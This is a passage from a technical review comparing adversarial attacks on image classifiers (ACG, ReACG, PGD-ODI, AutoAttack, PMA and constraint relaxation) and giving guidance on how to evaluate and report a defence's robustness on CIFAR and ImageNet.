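Yamamura and colleagues also wanted to measure variety among the images that an attack visits. Their Diversity Index looks at the last ten search points. Choose a distance $\theta$ and call two points neighbours if they are no further apart than that. The clustering coefficient $C(\theta)$ then measures how often two points that share a neighbour are also neighbours of each other. It is 1 when all ten points are neighbours and 0 when none are. The index averages over all distances up to $M$, the greatest possible distance between two points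 in the ball:

$$\mathrm{DI} = \frac{1}{M}\int_0^M \big(1 - C(\theta)\big)\,d\theta.$$

The index is at most 0.05 if all ten points lie within 5% of $M$ of each other, and 0.6 if every pair is 60% of $M$ apart. A search that jumps back and forth between two small groups of points scores close to zero even when the groups are far apart. This seems right, because the search reaches no new areas after the first few jumps.

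ACG's search points were more diverse than APGD's by this measure, but a high index does not prove that an attack is effective. With Euclidean distances, ten uniformly random points in a CIFAR-10 ball would score about 0.41, yet random points rarely fool a defended classifier. An attack has to use its variety to find a promising region and then increase the loss there.

To test when the variety matters, the researchers switched methods partway through an attack on MMA. One version started with conjugate directions and finished with gradient steps, and the other did the reverse.

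| Directions used | Success rate on MMA |
|---|---|
| Gradient steps throughout (APGD) | 49.67% |
| Gradient steps first, conjugate directions later | about 49.7% |
| Conjugate directions throughout (ACG) | 55.77% |
| Conjugate directions first, gradient steps later | 55.84% |

All of ACG's advantage on this model comes from the early part of the search, when conjugate directions find a better region than gradient steps do. After that, switching to gradient steps works just as well as continuing with conjugate directions (the difference of 0.07 points is seven images in 10,000). An attack that starts with gradient steps gains practically nothing by switching to conjugate directions later.

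The shared step-size rule is a likely reason. Early steps are as wide as the ball, so a change of direction can move the image to a very different point. Later steps are much shorter, and the attack returns to its best point whenever it shortens them, so a new direction mostly leads to a nearby point.

Like ODI, ACG explores first and climbs the loss afterwards. ODI explores without using the loss, whereas ACG explores with steps meant to increase it. However, MMA is an unusual model, and on a typical one ACG's whole advantage would be too small to break down this way.

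### New starts or more steps?

An attack that can leave the region where it started should depend less on its starting point. One ACG run matched or beat five APGD runs on 49 models, which seems to support this idea. But on MMA, restarts helped ACG more than they helped APGD, and they should add little to an attack that hardly depends on its start.

| Attack on MMA | One run | Five runs | Gain in points |
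|---|---|---|---|
| APGD | 48.73% | 49.67% | 0.94 |
| ACG | 53.40% | 55.77% | 2.37 |

APGD even has an advantage in this comparison, because its first run leaves more images for the extra runs to break. APGD's four extra runs broke 1.8% of the images that survived its first run, while ACG's broke 5.1% of those that survived its own.

Each extra run adds both a new starting point and another 100 steps. Yamamura and colleagues therefore also ran ACG once for 500 steps from the centre, with no randomness anywhere in the attack. This did about as well as the five restarts, so ACG could make the gain without new starting points, by taking 400 more steps from the original one.

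The new starts still mattered, because if ACG had run the same 100 steps from the centre five times, it would have produced the same result each time. New starts and a longer run are two ways to use the same amount of computation, and on MMA they happened to work about equally well.

A 500-step run also keeps the largest step size for longer than a 100-step run, because the checkpoints scale with the number of steps. The first checkpoint comes at step 110 instead of step 22, so the attack can take five times as many steps at that size before the size can be reduced. In the switching test on MMA, all of ACG's advantage came from those early steps.

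Xie and colleagues compared longer runs with more restarts for a different attack, their Probability Margin Attack (PMA), by dividing 100 steps among one, two or five runs. A single run was the strongest on all six models tested. Five runs left accuracy 0.23 to 0.46 points higher than one run did, even though PMA changes the first stage of its search from one restart to the next. The result may not carry over to ACG, and 20 steps may be too few for PMA's two stages. But it shows that adding restarts can weaken an attack when the total number of steps is fixed.

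Restarts still help ACG when they are added to a full run. *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* reports that accuracy kept falling as the number of uniform restarts rose, on both CIFAR and ImageNet models.

ACG therefore depends less on its start only in a limited sense. Someone who can do only one run, from the usual starting point, will generally lose less with ACG than with APGD. But the 2022 results don't show that ACG reaches the same result from every starting point. Its first run gives the same result every time, but that doesn't show it either, since a deterministic attack can still get stuck because of where it starts. A direct test would run ACG from several kinds of start, including ODI points, with the same number of steps each time.

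### Where ACG loses

The exception in 2022, the model by Addepalli and colleagues, is minor. If APGD breaks 0.21 percentage points more of a CIFAR test set, it breaks 21 more images.

In 2024, *Enhancing Output Diversity* found more exceptions when it compared single runs on 30 newer models. With the margin loss, ACG beat APGD on 27 of them. The other three come from one research group, and each combines two networks. APGD left their accuracy 0.19, 0.36 and 0.94 points lower than ACG did. The 0.94-point gap is larger than any of ACG's gains with the margin loss.

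In their 2024 work on balanced attacks, Yamamura and colleagues say a strong attack needs both diversification (finding many different peaks in the loss quickly) and intensification (climbing a nearby peak quickly). ACG uses some of its steps on jumps that may lower the loss. If the leading wrong class was already the right target and the image needs careful climbing, those steps are wasted, and APGD may succeed where ACG runs out of steps.

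This is a reasonable explanation for the losses, but the evidence for it is mixed. On the combined model for CIFAR-10, making ACG's search still more varied weakened the attack, leaving the model with 70.10% accuracy instead of 69.78% when the margin loss was used. On the two combined models for CIFAR-100, the same changes strengthened the attack slightly.

### ReACG

The more varied version is ReACG, which reduces very large values of $\beta$ and delays the first checkpoint. In a run of 100 steps, its checkpoints come at steps 43, 62, 70, 78, 86 and 94. It can therefore halve the step size at most six times instead of eight, so an attack that starts with steps of 16 levels never takes steps smaller than a quarter of a level.

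The new checkpoints follow from the same idea as the switching test, since they lengthen the period of wide steps, but their direct effect is small. On the five CIFAR-10 models used to choose them, they lowered accuracy under the margin loss by at most 0.16 points compared with the old schedule, and on one model raised it by 0.01.

ReACG's main test covered the top ten models for each of three datasets on RobustBench as of October 2023. All three attacks started from the original image and took 100 steps. The averages below are calculated from the individual results with the margin loss.

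| Dataset | Classes | ACG's average gain over APGD | ReACG's average gain over ACG |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.21 points | 0.04 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.23 points | 0.12 points |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.57 points | 0.20 points |

The researchers state that ReACG did better than APGD and ACG on 90% of the 30 models. This is correct for each attack separately, since ReACG beat each on 27 models, but it beat both on 25. With the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, which divides the margin loss by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, it beat both on 28.

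ReACG works best on ImageNet, where it came first on all ten models with either loss. The researchers attribute this to the number of classes, since a more varied search helps more with 999 wrong classes to choose from than with nine. Their count of target classes is consistent with this explanation. ReACG stayed with a single target class on fewer images than ACG did, and tried more than two on more images.

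The ImageNet tests differ in other ways too, such as a tighter limit of 4/255, larger images and newer kinds of network. The two CIFAR datasets make a fairer comparison because they share a limit and an image size. Excluding the combined models, ReACG's average gain over ACG is 0.08 points with ten classes and 0.12 with a hundred. The difference is in the expected direction but too small to be conclusive.

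The researchers tested each change separately on nine of the models to see which one matters. With the margin loss, rescaling alone improved on ACG for six models, and the new checkpoints alone did so for seven. On the three ImageNet models, each change alone helped by 0.04 to 0.12 points.

On CIFAR, ReACG typically beats the original ACG up to about 200 steps, but from about 400 steps the original lowers the model's accuracy more. On ImageNet, ReACG stays ahead at every step count up to 1,000. Perhaps a long run gives the original schedule enough time to explore CIFAR's ten or hundred classes, so that further wide steps only delay raising the loss. An evaluator running many steps on a CIFAR model therefore has no clear reason to prefer ReACG.

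### A test by other researchers

The same research group developed ACG and ReACG and ran all of the comparisons with APGD described so far. Xie and colleagues provide an outside check in the supplement to their CVPR 2025 paper, where they ran ACG for 100 steps on seven CIFAR-10 models. Their main paper gives results for APGD with the margin loss on the same models, and the ReACG study also includes all seven. The table shows the accuracy left after each attack on six of the models, with the ReACG study as the 2024 test and Xie and colleagues' as the 2025 test. It omits the seventh model because Xie and colleagues report exactly the same accuracies for it as for model F under both ACG and another attack, probably because of a copying error.

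| Model | APGD, 2024 test | APGD, 2025 test | ACG, 2024 test | ACG, 2025 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71.57% | 71.54% | 71.25% | 71.58% |
| B | 68.57% | 68.55% | 68.34% | 68.63% |
| C | 68.28% | 68.18% | 68.02% | 68.26% |
| D | 67.71% | 67.70% | 67.54% | 67.78% |
| E | 65.57% | 65.52% | 65.35% | 65.62% |
| F (two networks combined) | 69.42% | 69.28% | 69.78% | 69.39% |

In the 2024 test, ACG beats APGD on models A to E by 0.17 to 0.32 points. In the 2025 test, it loses to APGD on all six models by 0.04 to 0.11 points and does about as well as ordinary PGD with the margin loss.

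The two groups' APGD figures are never more than 0.14 points apart, but their ACG figures differ more. On models A to E, Xie and colleagues' version of ACG left accuracy 0.24 to 0.33 points higher than the other group's, enough to erase ACG's lead. The difference probably comes from how each group ran ACG rather than from the models or the test images.

Xie and colleagues do not say which loss or starting point they used for APGD. Cross-entropy is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because using it with APGD on these models raised the measured accuracies by about two points or more, far more than the two sets of results differ. The cause could be a different starting point or a difference in the code.

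Neither group is neutral. ACG's inventors ran the 2024 test, and they know best how to run ACG and have the most reason to want it to succeed. Xie and colleagues treated ACG as a minor rival to their own attack, PMA, which left accuracy 0.91 to 0.98 points lower than ACG did on the six models in the table. Nobody outside the original group appears to have published a comparable test of ReACG.

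## Do AutoAttack and newer attacks already find what ACG and PGD-ODI find?

Papers that propose a defence usually report AutoAttack results already, and RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank models. If AutoAttack finds everything that ACG and PGD-ODI find, running them too wastes time.

The objection is largely right about accuracy. On six strong CIFAR-10 models, AutoAttack left accuracy 0.55 to 1.72 points lower than one run of ACG. Some newer attacks nearly match AutoAttack using about 100 gradients per image. But AutoAttack misses adversarial examples that other attacks find, including some that it missed with a hundred random seeds.

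### The four parts of AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order, and each one works only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. The standard version consists of:

1. APGD-CE, which is APGD with the cross-entropy loss and no target class.
2. APGD-T, which is APGD aimed at one wrong class at a time. It tries the nine wrong classes with the highest logits, for 100 steps each.
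3. FAB-T, which also aims at one class at a time but looks for the smallest change that produces a mistake. It treats the boundary between two classes as flat, moves to it, then steps back towards the original image and tries again. The image counts as broken if the change fits within epsilon.
4. Square, which alters random square patches and keeps a change if it brings the image closer to a mistake. It needs only the classifier's scores, so useless gradients can't mislead it.

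APGD-T uses a form of the DLR loss. Croce and Hein introduced this loss because rescaling the logits can defeat both cross-entropy and the margin loss. With $z_{\pi_1}, z_{\pi_2}, \dots$ for the logits from highest to lowest, the version without a target is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}.$$

For the cat picture with logits 4 (cat), 2 (dog) and −1 (ship), the margin loss is −2 and the DLR loss is −2/5, or −0.4. If a defence multiplies all its logits by 100, the margin loss becomes −200 but the DLR loss stays at −0.4. As with the margin loss, a DLR loss above zero means the attack has succeeded.

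Because of the division, the attack also pushes down the logit of the third-placed class, even if the adversarial example belongs to that class. In the cat example, where ship is third, the gradient of the DLR loss has a weight of 0.2 on the dog logit, −0.12 on the cat logit and −0.08 on the ship logit.

The targeted version, for a chosen wrong class $t$, is

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - \tfrac{1}{2}(z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})}.$$

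### Why a target class can replace a good start

In the earlier example, PGD followed wrong class B and missed an adversarial example that belonged to C. APGD-T also misses it when targeting B, but it makes another run that targets C. That run increases C's margin from any starting point and reaches the adversarial example, which an ODI restart finds only half the time.

Nine runs cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but leave 90 untried on CIFAR-100 and 990 on ImageNet, although the untried classes are the ones with the lowest logits.

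MultiTargeted uses the same idea with the margin loss and divides the available steps equally among the targets.

Choosing a target class doesn't help if the gradient towards that class initially points in the wrong direction, as in the made-up example of imbalanced gradients. That example had only one wrong class, so a targeted attack follows the same misleading gradient as an untargeted one.

### What each part of AutoAttack adds

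*Less Is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, July 2025) tested AutoAttack's components separately on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Three of the four models are ordinary robust networks, and the fourth relies on gradient masking. The table gives the accuracy left after adding each component, with random starts switched on. A query is one forward or one backward pass through the network.

| Model | APGD-CE | + APGD-T | + FAB-T | + Square |
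|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 71.4% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| PreActResNet-18 | 61.2% | 58.6% | 58.6% | 58.6% |
| XCiT-L12 | 60.0% | 58.1% | 58.0% | 58.0% |
| Gradient-masking model | 34.4% | 23.3% | 23.3% | 13.7% |
| *Queries per image on the first model* | *196* | *1,440* | *3,290* | *6,683* |

On the ordinary models, FAB-T and Square together broke at most one image in 1,000 that APGD-CE and APGD-T had missed, although they used 78% of the queries on the first model. On the gradient-masking model, Square broke 96 images that the three gradient attacks had missed. ACG and PGD-ODI both follow gradients, so neither is a substitute for Square.

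Melis and colleagues recommend APGD-CE and APGD-T for ordinary robust models, and the full set if an evaluator suspects gradient masking.

They also switched off the random starts in all four attacks, which changed the final result by at most one image in 1,000 on the ordinary models and by two on the other model. This fits the earlier finding that PGD does about equally well from the original image and from a uniform start. But it is weak evidence against ODI, because the original image and the random starts in this test give nearly the same logits. APGD-T also tries every wrong class on CIFAR-10, which leaves less for a new start to add.

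### ACG and AutoAttack on the same models

The six models A to F from the earlier tests of ACG allow a direct comparison. The ACG figures in the next table come from its inventors' 2024 test, which was more favourable to ACG than the 2025 test on the first five models. The other figures come from Xie and colleagues, whose own attack, PMA, also uses one run of 100 steps.

| Model | ACG | PMA | AutoAttack | ACG minus AutoAttack, in points |
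|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71.25% | 70.67% | 70.70% | 0.55 |
| B | 68.34% | 67.72% | 67.75% | 0.59 |
| C | 68.02% | 67.33% | 67.31% | 0.71 |
| D | 67.54% | 66.80% | 66.59% | 0.95 |
| E | 65.35% | 64.69% | 64.68% | 0.67 |
| F (two networks combined) | 69.78% | 68.43% | 68.06% | 1.72 |

ACG is weaker than AutoAttack on every model, but it needs much less computation. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that AutoAttack averaged 5,338 forward passes and 1,322 backward passes per image on model C. One ACG run needs about 100 of each. For the two models at the top of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the paper gives AutoAttack's running time as 114.6 and 177 hours on a single graphics processor.

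Most of AutoAttack's lead over ACG comes from targeting each class. On model C, the targeted APGD attack alone left robust accuracy at 67.35%, only 0.04 points higher than the full AutoAttack did, and used 639 backward passes.

PMA is a more serious alternative to ACG because it needs about the same amount of compute and left lower accuracy on all six models. Across all 29 models that Xie and colleagues tested, the accuracy PMA left was never more than 0.37 points above AutoAttack's. On one ImageNet model, PMA took 718 seconds to attack 10,000 images, and AutoAttack took 22,328.

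There are fewer current results for ODI. Xie and colleagues also tested Liu and colleagues' Adaptive Auto Attack, which uses adaptive direction initialisation. On models A to E, it left accuracy 0.51 to 1.38 points higher than PMA did. The 100-step limit probably put it at a disadvantage, because it relies on many restarts.

### Attacks that change the loss

Several alternatives to ODI and ACG keep PGD's basic update but change the loss during the run. The early steps find a region to search, much as ODI does, and the later steps search it for an input the model misclassifies.

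Sriramanan and colleagues' GAMA-PGD attack adds a second term to the margin loss. This term rewards outputs that differ from those for the original image, and its weight falls to zero during the run. Ma and colleagues' Margin Decomposition (MD) attack first either raises the leading wrong-class logit or lowers the true-class logit, then uses the full margin loss.

In *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022) switch between standard losses. Their main attack divides 100 steps equally among cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR. They point out that each stage provides the starting point for the next.

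In tests on 25 models, switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss halfway through an attack always beat using either loss throughout. On the 15 CIFAR-10 models, switching lowered accuracy by an average of 1.05 points more than the better single loss did. Switching from the margin loss to DLR barely helped, presumably because the two losses are similar.

Cross-entropy probably helps at the beginning because its gradient combines all the wrong classes, although in the example with classes B and C this was enough in only one of the two versions.

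RST, the 2019 model by Carmon and colleagues, was used in the original tests of both ODI and ACG, so we can compare the two with these other attacks. The first three rows below come from those tests, and the rest from Antoniou and colleagues.

| Attack on RST | Steps per image | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with margin loss, five runs | 500 | 60.41% |
| ACG, five runs | 500 | 59.97% |
| PGD-ODI, 20 runs | 400 to 440 | 59.93% |
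| PGD with margin loss, one run | 100 | 60.86% |
| Alternating losses, fixed steps, one run | 100 | 59.97% |
| GAMA-PGD, one run | 100 | 59.84% |
| MD, one run | 100 | 59.83% |
| Alternating losses with MD's shrinking steps, one run | 100 | 59.72% |
| The same, five runs | 500 | 59.67% |

ACG and PGD-ODI perform almost equally here. A single run with alternating losses matches ACG in a fifth of the steps, and the other single-run attacks that change the loss do slightly better. PGD-ODI split its steps among restarts, which left only about 20 for each run.

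AutoAttack may find adversarial examples that even these attacks miss. Doldo and colleagues report that their PGD attack, which left RST with 62.01% accuracy, came within three points of the result from RobustBench's ensemble. The ensemble therefore leaves RST with at least about 59% accuracy, so the best result in the table is at most 0.7 points above the ensemble's.

ODI does better on HYDRA, another model in both sets of tests. Liu and colleagues' five ODI restarts of 30 steps left accuracy at 57.36%. GAMA-PGD left it at 57.49% after one run of 100 steps and 57.37% after five runs, while MD left it at 57.31% and 57.23%, respectively. With about 150 steps, PGD-ODI is competitive with attacks that change the loss.

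Antoniou and colleagues also report that their attack beats FAB, APGD with cross-entropy and APGD with DLR on all 15 CIFAR-10 models. But they ran all three without target classes to keep the amount of computation equal. This is a fair comparison between single attacks, but it doesn't show that their attack beats AutoAttack, which gets most of its strength from the targeted version of APGD.

### Newer ways to combine losses

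A result from April 2026 suggests that very little cross-entropy may be enough. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity use cross-entropy for the gradient that APGD computes before its main loop, then switch to DLR. By their description, cross-entropy decides only the first step, which in APGD is as long as the ball is wide.

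An extended version adds a few steps that push the image away from the class in tenth place, which on CIFAR-10 is the least likely one. According to their formula, these steps raise the true-class logit relative to that class's logit, so they can begin by making the classifier more confident in the right answer, as some ODI draws do. The attack repeats these steps until the choice of tenth-placed class stabilises.

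On model C, the results were:

| Version of APGD | Accuracy left | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy throughout | 70.28% | 272 s |
| DLR first, then cross-entropy | 69.55% | 274 s |
| DLR throughout | 68.23% | 276 s |
| Cross-entropy first, then DLR | 67.67% | 276 s |
| Extended version | 67.44% | 275 s |
| Targeted APGD | 67.29% | 1,938 s |

The extended version came within 0.15 points of targeted APGD in about a seventh of the time. Al-Najjar and Jelasity found it within 0.18 points of targeted APGD in 11 of 12 settings. In the other, a model for SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the gap was 0.70 points. For four of the models, they used five restarts of the faster attack, which saved much less time.

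PMA achieves a similar transition with a single formula. Its loss is the difference between two probabilities,

$$\mathrm{PM} = p_{\max} - p_y,$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the highest wrong-class probability and $p_y$ the true-class probability. Xie and colleagues show that its gradient is

$$\nabla \mathrm{PM} = p_y\,\nabla(-\log p_y) + p_{\max}\,\nabla(\log p_{\max}).$$

The first term is the cross-entropy gradient, and the second raises the probability of the leading wrong class. For the cat picture, $p_y$ is 0.88 and $p_{\max}$ is 0.12, so the first term has about seven times the weight of the second. Near the decision boundary, the two probabilities are almost equal, and $\log p_{\max} - \log p_y$ equals the difference between the two logits, so the sum is approximately proportional to the gradient of the margin loss.

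PMA therefore moves from cross-entropy towards the margin loss as the attack progresses, without a fixed switching point. It also uses only one of the two probabilities for the first 25 of its 100 steps, as MD does with logits.

The loss itself affects how far an attack lowers accuracy. In ordinary 100-step PGD on 11 ImageNet models, the probability margin loss lowered accuracy by 0.59 to 1.56 points more than the best of cross-entropy, DLR and the margin loss. On the ten CIFAR-10 models, the difference was usually about 0.1 to 0.2 points.

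### An attack that leaves the ball for a while

The constraint relaxation (CR) attack by Pan and colleagues temporarily allows changes larger than epsilon. It first runs PGD and uses the resulting probabilities to choose a few likely target classes. For each target, it restarts from the original image and increases the margin between that class and the true one.

Suppose the limit is 8 levels. CR starts with a step size of 4 levels and lets colour values change by up to 12 for the first ten steps. It then restores the limit of 8, except on one step that cuts every change back to at most 4. After 30 steps, it halves the step size and repeats the pattern with limits of 10, 8 and 6 levels. After every step, it clips a copy of the image to the real limit and counts a success only if the model misclassifies that copy.

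This can take the search past a barrier near the edge of the ball and back inside at another point. CR reduced accuracy more than AutoAttack did on 95 of 105 models. The difference ranged from 0.07 to 0.71 points on models A to F and was largest on F.

CR's small lead over AutoAttack comes from the relaxed limit, but its choice of targets and the rest of its procedure almost match AutoAttack without that limit. On six models, keeping the normal limit throughout raised accuracy under attack by 0.12 to 0.27 points, which put CR within 0.09 points of AutoAttack. CR also saves time by restarting only on images the model seems close to misclassifying.

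Pan and colleagues report that CR uses 38 times fewer forward passes and 16 times fewer backward passes than AutoAttack. These numbers are hard to reconcile with their stated settings. On model B, CR averaged 62 backward passes per image, yet 67.55% of the images survived the attack. If each surviving image received the stated 150 steps for even one target, the average would be at least 101. CR would still need far less computation than AutoAttack, but the reduction may be smaller than reported.

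On model B, CR broke 18 images that AutoAttack had missed. When AutoAttack was rerun on these images with 100 seeds, which changed its random starts and the patches that Square tried, it failed every time on ten of them. On the other eight, its success rate was between 5% and 47%.

Some of AutoAttack's original failures were therefore due to chance, and another restart could correct them. For the other ten, a different kind of search is a better use of time than more random starts. However, CR is not always the stronger attack. On model C, it broke 15 images that AutoAttack missed, but AutoAttack broke five that CR missed.

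### Does plain PGD beat APGD?

ACG and two of AutoAttack's attacks use APGD's step-size rule, so a failure of APGD would matter for all of them. Doldo and colleagues claim that plain PGD is often stronger than APGD, based on seven CIFAR models. With cross-entropy loss, PGD reduced accuracy more than APGD did on five of the models, and the difference was more than seven percentage points on four of those five.

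Other groups have tested APGD with cross-entropy on four of those models:

| Model | PGD, Doldo and colleagues | APGD, Doldo and colleagues | APGD, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| RST, CIFAR-10 | 62.02% | 69.35% | 61.74% (Antoniou and colleagues) |
| XCiT-L12, CIFAR-10 | 59.05% | 70.09% | about 60% (Melis and colleagues) |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 48.19% | 48.41% | 48.14% (Xie and colleagues) |
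| XCiT-L12, CIFAR-100 | 38.93% | 38.46% | 38.93% (Xie and colleagues) |

Doldo and colleagues gave APGD five restarts and the other groups gave it one, so Doldo and colleagues' APGD figures should be lower. Instead, they are seven to ten points higher on the first two models. The cause is unknown, but a problem with those runs is more likely than a weakness in APGD.

Larger comparisons also favour APGD. With cross-entropy, it beat PGD on all 15 CIFAR-10 models tested by Antoniou and colleagues and on 26 of 29 models tested by Xie and colleagues. The differences were small, at most 0.52 points.

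The main proposal by Doldo and colleagues, to stop PGD early once it returns to an image it has already visited, doesn't depend on this comparison. PGD with a fixed step size always takes the same next step from the same image, so after returning to one it would repeat the same cycle forever. Stopping early therefore doesn't change the final result.

With up to 1,000 steps per image, this rule saved about 90% of the steps on four ImageNet models and 42% on a fifth. On the CIFAR models, the saving ranged from under 2% to over 96%.

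They also used the saved steps for new uniform starts, with a total of 500 steps per image. Accuracy fell by 0.10 to 0.34 points on five models and rose slightly on the other two. Uniform restarts again added little, even when they replaced steps that could not have broken the image.

PGD-ODI also uses fixed steps after initialisation, so an evaluator could instead draw a new ODI start each time PGD enters a cycle. The rule doesn't directly apply to ACG. ACG's next move depends on its previous direction and current step size, so it can return to the same image and then move to a new one.

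### What ACG and PGD-ODI could still add

Neither ACG nor PGD-ODI is now the best low-compute replacement for AutoAttack. PMA comes closer to AutoAttack than ACG does with the same number of steps, and alternating losses match ACG's result on RST with a fifth of the compute. PGD-ODI does better on HYDRA, but current results don't show that it would match PMA on newer models.

A weaker attack can still be useful if it breaks images that a stronger one misses. On model F, Xie and colleagues measured an accuracy of 69.55% under PGD with DLR and 68.43% under PMA, but only 68.04% of images withstood both attacks. When they combined 17 attacks, accuracy on the ten CIFAR-10 models was 0.07 to 0.99 points lower than with AutoAttack. The 17 included neither ACG nor PGD-ODI, so the experiment doesn't show how many new images these two would break.

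On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack probably already breaks most of the images that ACG breaks. When ACG broke an image that APGD had missed, it had nearly always moved towards a different class from APGD, and AutoAttack's APGD-T tries all nine wrong classes. ACG could add more on ImageNet, where APGD-T skips 990 classes and where ACG and ReACG made their largest average gains over APGD.

ODI overlaps less with existing attacks because it can start by raising the true-class logit or moving towards a mixture of classes, so it is a more promising addition against defences with imbalanced gradients. Square may already succeed in some of those cases, since it doesn't follow gradients.

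ACG could also start from ODI points, but the combined gain might be less than the sum of the two separate gains, since both methods mainly help early in the search. ACG's first step is as wide as the ball, so it can overwrite the ODI start in one step, while PGD's smaller steps cannot. The ODI point would still determine the first gradient, and so which wrong class ACG moves towards first. A smaller first step would preserve more of the ODI start but lose some of the early exploration that makes ACG effective.

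## How should a defence be tested and the result reported?

A model may classify an image correctly under ACG but misclassify it under a targeted attack, and an image that withstands both may still fall to PGD from an ODI start. A fair test therefore uses several attacks and counts an image as successfully defended only if it withstands all of them. A standard set of attacks can still miss a weakness specific to one defence. However, testers can recognise some faulty results before running an attack that needs a lot of compute.

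### Fix the threat model and rule out impossible results

The evaluator should settle the threat model before seeing any results. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* puts this first among the principles it takes from the 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues.

Whether a defence looks good can depend on how the attack's changes to the image are limited. *Adversarial Frontiers* reports a CIFAR-10 network that kept 66.5% accuracy on 1,000 images under AutoAttack when no colour value could move by more than 8 levels. Its accuracy was 9.1% when the limit was instead a total change of 12, summed over all colour values, with each value on a scale from 0 to 1.

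Rankings also depend on epsilon. In the same study, all ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two places over a range of L-infinity limits, but only one pair of L-infinity curves crossed above the customary limit. Testing at several values of epsilon shows whether a lead holds generally or only at one limit.

Testing with large values of epsilon also helps catch mistakes. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) describes a defence with a reported accuracy of over 60% on MNIST when the attacker could change each pixel by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. At that limit, the attacker can turn every digit into the same plain grey picture. The classifier must give that picture one label, so with ten equally common classes it can be right at most 10% of the time.

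The same defence had a reported accuracy of 83% without an attack and 94% under attack. Accuracy under attack should never be the higher figure, because an attacker can leave the images unchanged. Evaluators can prevent this error by treating the original image as the first attack, so that every image the defence misclassifies without an attack also counts as a failure under attack.

### Start with a cheap attack

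One success settles an image if the classifier is deterministic, so later attacks need only the images that remain. Suppose the later attacks take 1,800 gradients per image: 400 for PGD-ODI, 500 for ACG and 900 for targeted APGD. If a first run of 100 steps leaves 57% of the images, the average cost is at most

$$100 + 0.57 \times 1800 = 1126$$

gradients per image, which saves at least 37%.

Dropping the images that the first attack broke doesn't change the combined result, but it makes the attacks hard to compare, because the later ones are never run on those images. Finding out which attack is stronger requires running each one on the full set.

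A test with few queries may be enough to reject a new defence. *Adversarial Frontiers* proposes attacking the new defence with 4,000 queries per image and comparing it with an established defence that has already been attacked with 12,000. More queries cannot raise the new defence's score, so if it is already below the established defence's measured score, it will stay below it. A better attack on the established defence could reverse the order, so this shortcut is safest when the gap is wide. In the paper's example, the gap was over 30 points at the customary limit.

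### Choose attacks that fail for different reasons

In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) retested several defences whose original evaluations had known flaws, and two that detect and reject attacked inputs. They ran APGD with two losses, then an attack they had repaired or adapted for each defence. The table gives the accuracy under attack on 100 images.

| Defence | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Adapted attack |
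|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Turning a weakness into a strength (detector) | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection (detector) | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Defensive distillation saturates the network's output and ruins the gradient, so an attack using cross-entropy fails completely, while one using DLR succeeds on every image. Against the first detector, cross-entropy is the stronger loss. An evaluator who tried only one loss could have reported 99% or 68% robust accuracy for a defence with almost no robustness.

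For an ordinary deterministic classifier, a reasonable set of attacks is:

- PGD-ODI with the margin loss, in case the usual starting points all lead towards the wrong target class or the gradients are imbalanced.
- ACG, in case the search needs to leave its first path.
- A targeted attack, which tries wrong classes that an untargeted search may never approach.
- Square or another gradient-free attack, in case the gradients are useless.

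If Square, which doesn't use gradients, fools the model on images where all the gradient attacks failed, the evaluator should suspect gradient masking. RobustBench flags such results as potentially flawed. Pintor and colleagues warn that this check takes a lot of computation and can miss faulty evaluations, since finding adversarial examples is harder without gradients.

As with restarts, one success by any attack is enough to count an image as broken, even if the run later moves away from it. However, Pintor and colleagues found that PGD in four popular libraries returned the last point of each run, even when only an earlier point was adversarial. In the original test of k-winners-take-all, this error hid a success on 23% of the images.

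### How much does a second attack add?

Yamamura and colleagues published the overlap between APGD and ACG on CIFAR-10, averaged over models. The totals match the results for five runs of each attack.

| | ACG succeeds | ACG fails |
|---|---|---|
| APGD succeeds | 42.27% | 0.06% |
| APGD fails | 0.68% | 56.99% |

Together, APGD and ACG break 42.27 + 0.06 + 0.68 = 43.01% of the images. Running ACG after APGD adds 0.68 points, or 68 images in a test set of 10,000, while running APGD after ACG adds only 0.06 points, or six images.

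Five runs of untargeted APGD are a poor use of time after five runs of ACG with the same loss. A targeted attack or ODI starts would probably add more, but no one has published the overlap between ACG and PGD-ODI to confirm this.

The 0.68 also makes ACG look slightly better than it is, because MMA alone accounts for at least a fifth of it. The 42.27% includes clean errors, so the overlap among real adversarial examples is smaller than it looks.

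### When do a few tenths of a point matter?

If a new attack breaks 30 of 10,000 test images that earlier attacks missed, the earlier robust accuracy was at least 0.3 percentage points too high for that test set. The 30 adversarial examples prove this without a statistical test.

Statistics matter when we ask whether one attack would also beat another on new images, and the attacks should then be compared image by image. Suppose the overlap figures described a single model with 10,000 test images, so that ACG broke 62 more images than APGD. If each attack had used its own random sample of images, the standard error of the difference would be about 70 images, and the lead would be very weak evidence that ACG would also win on new images.

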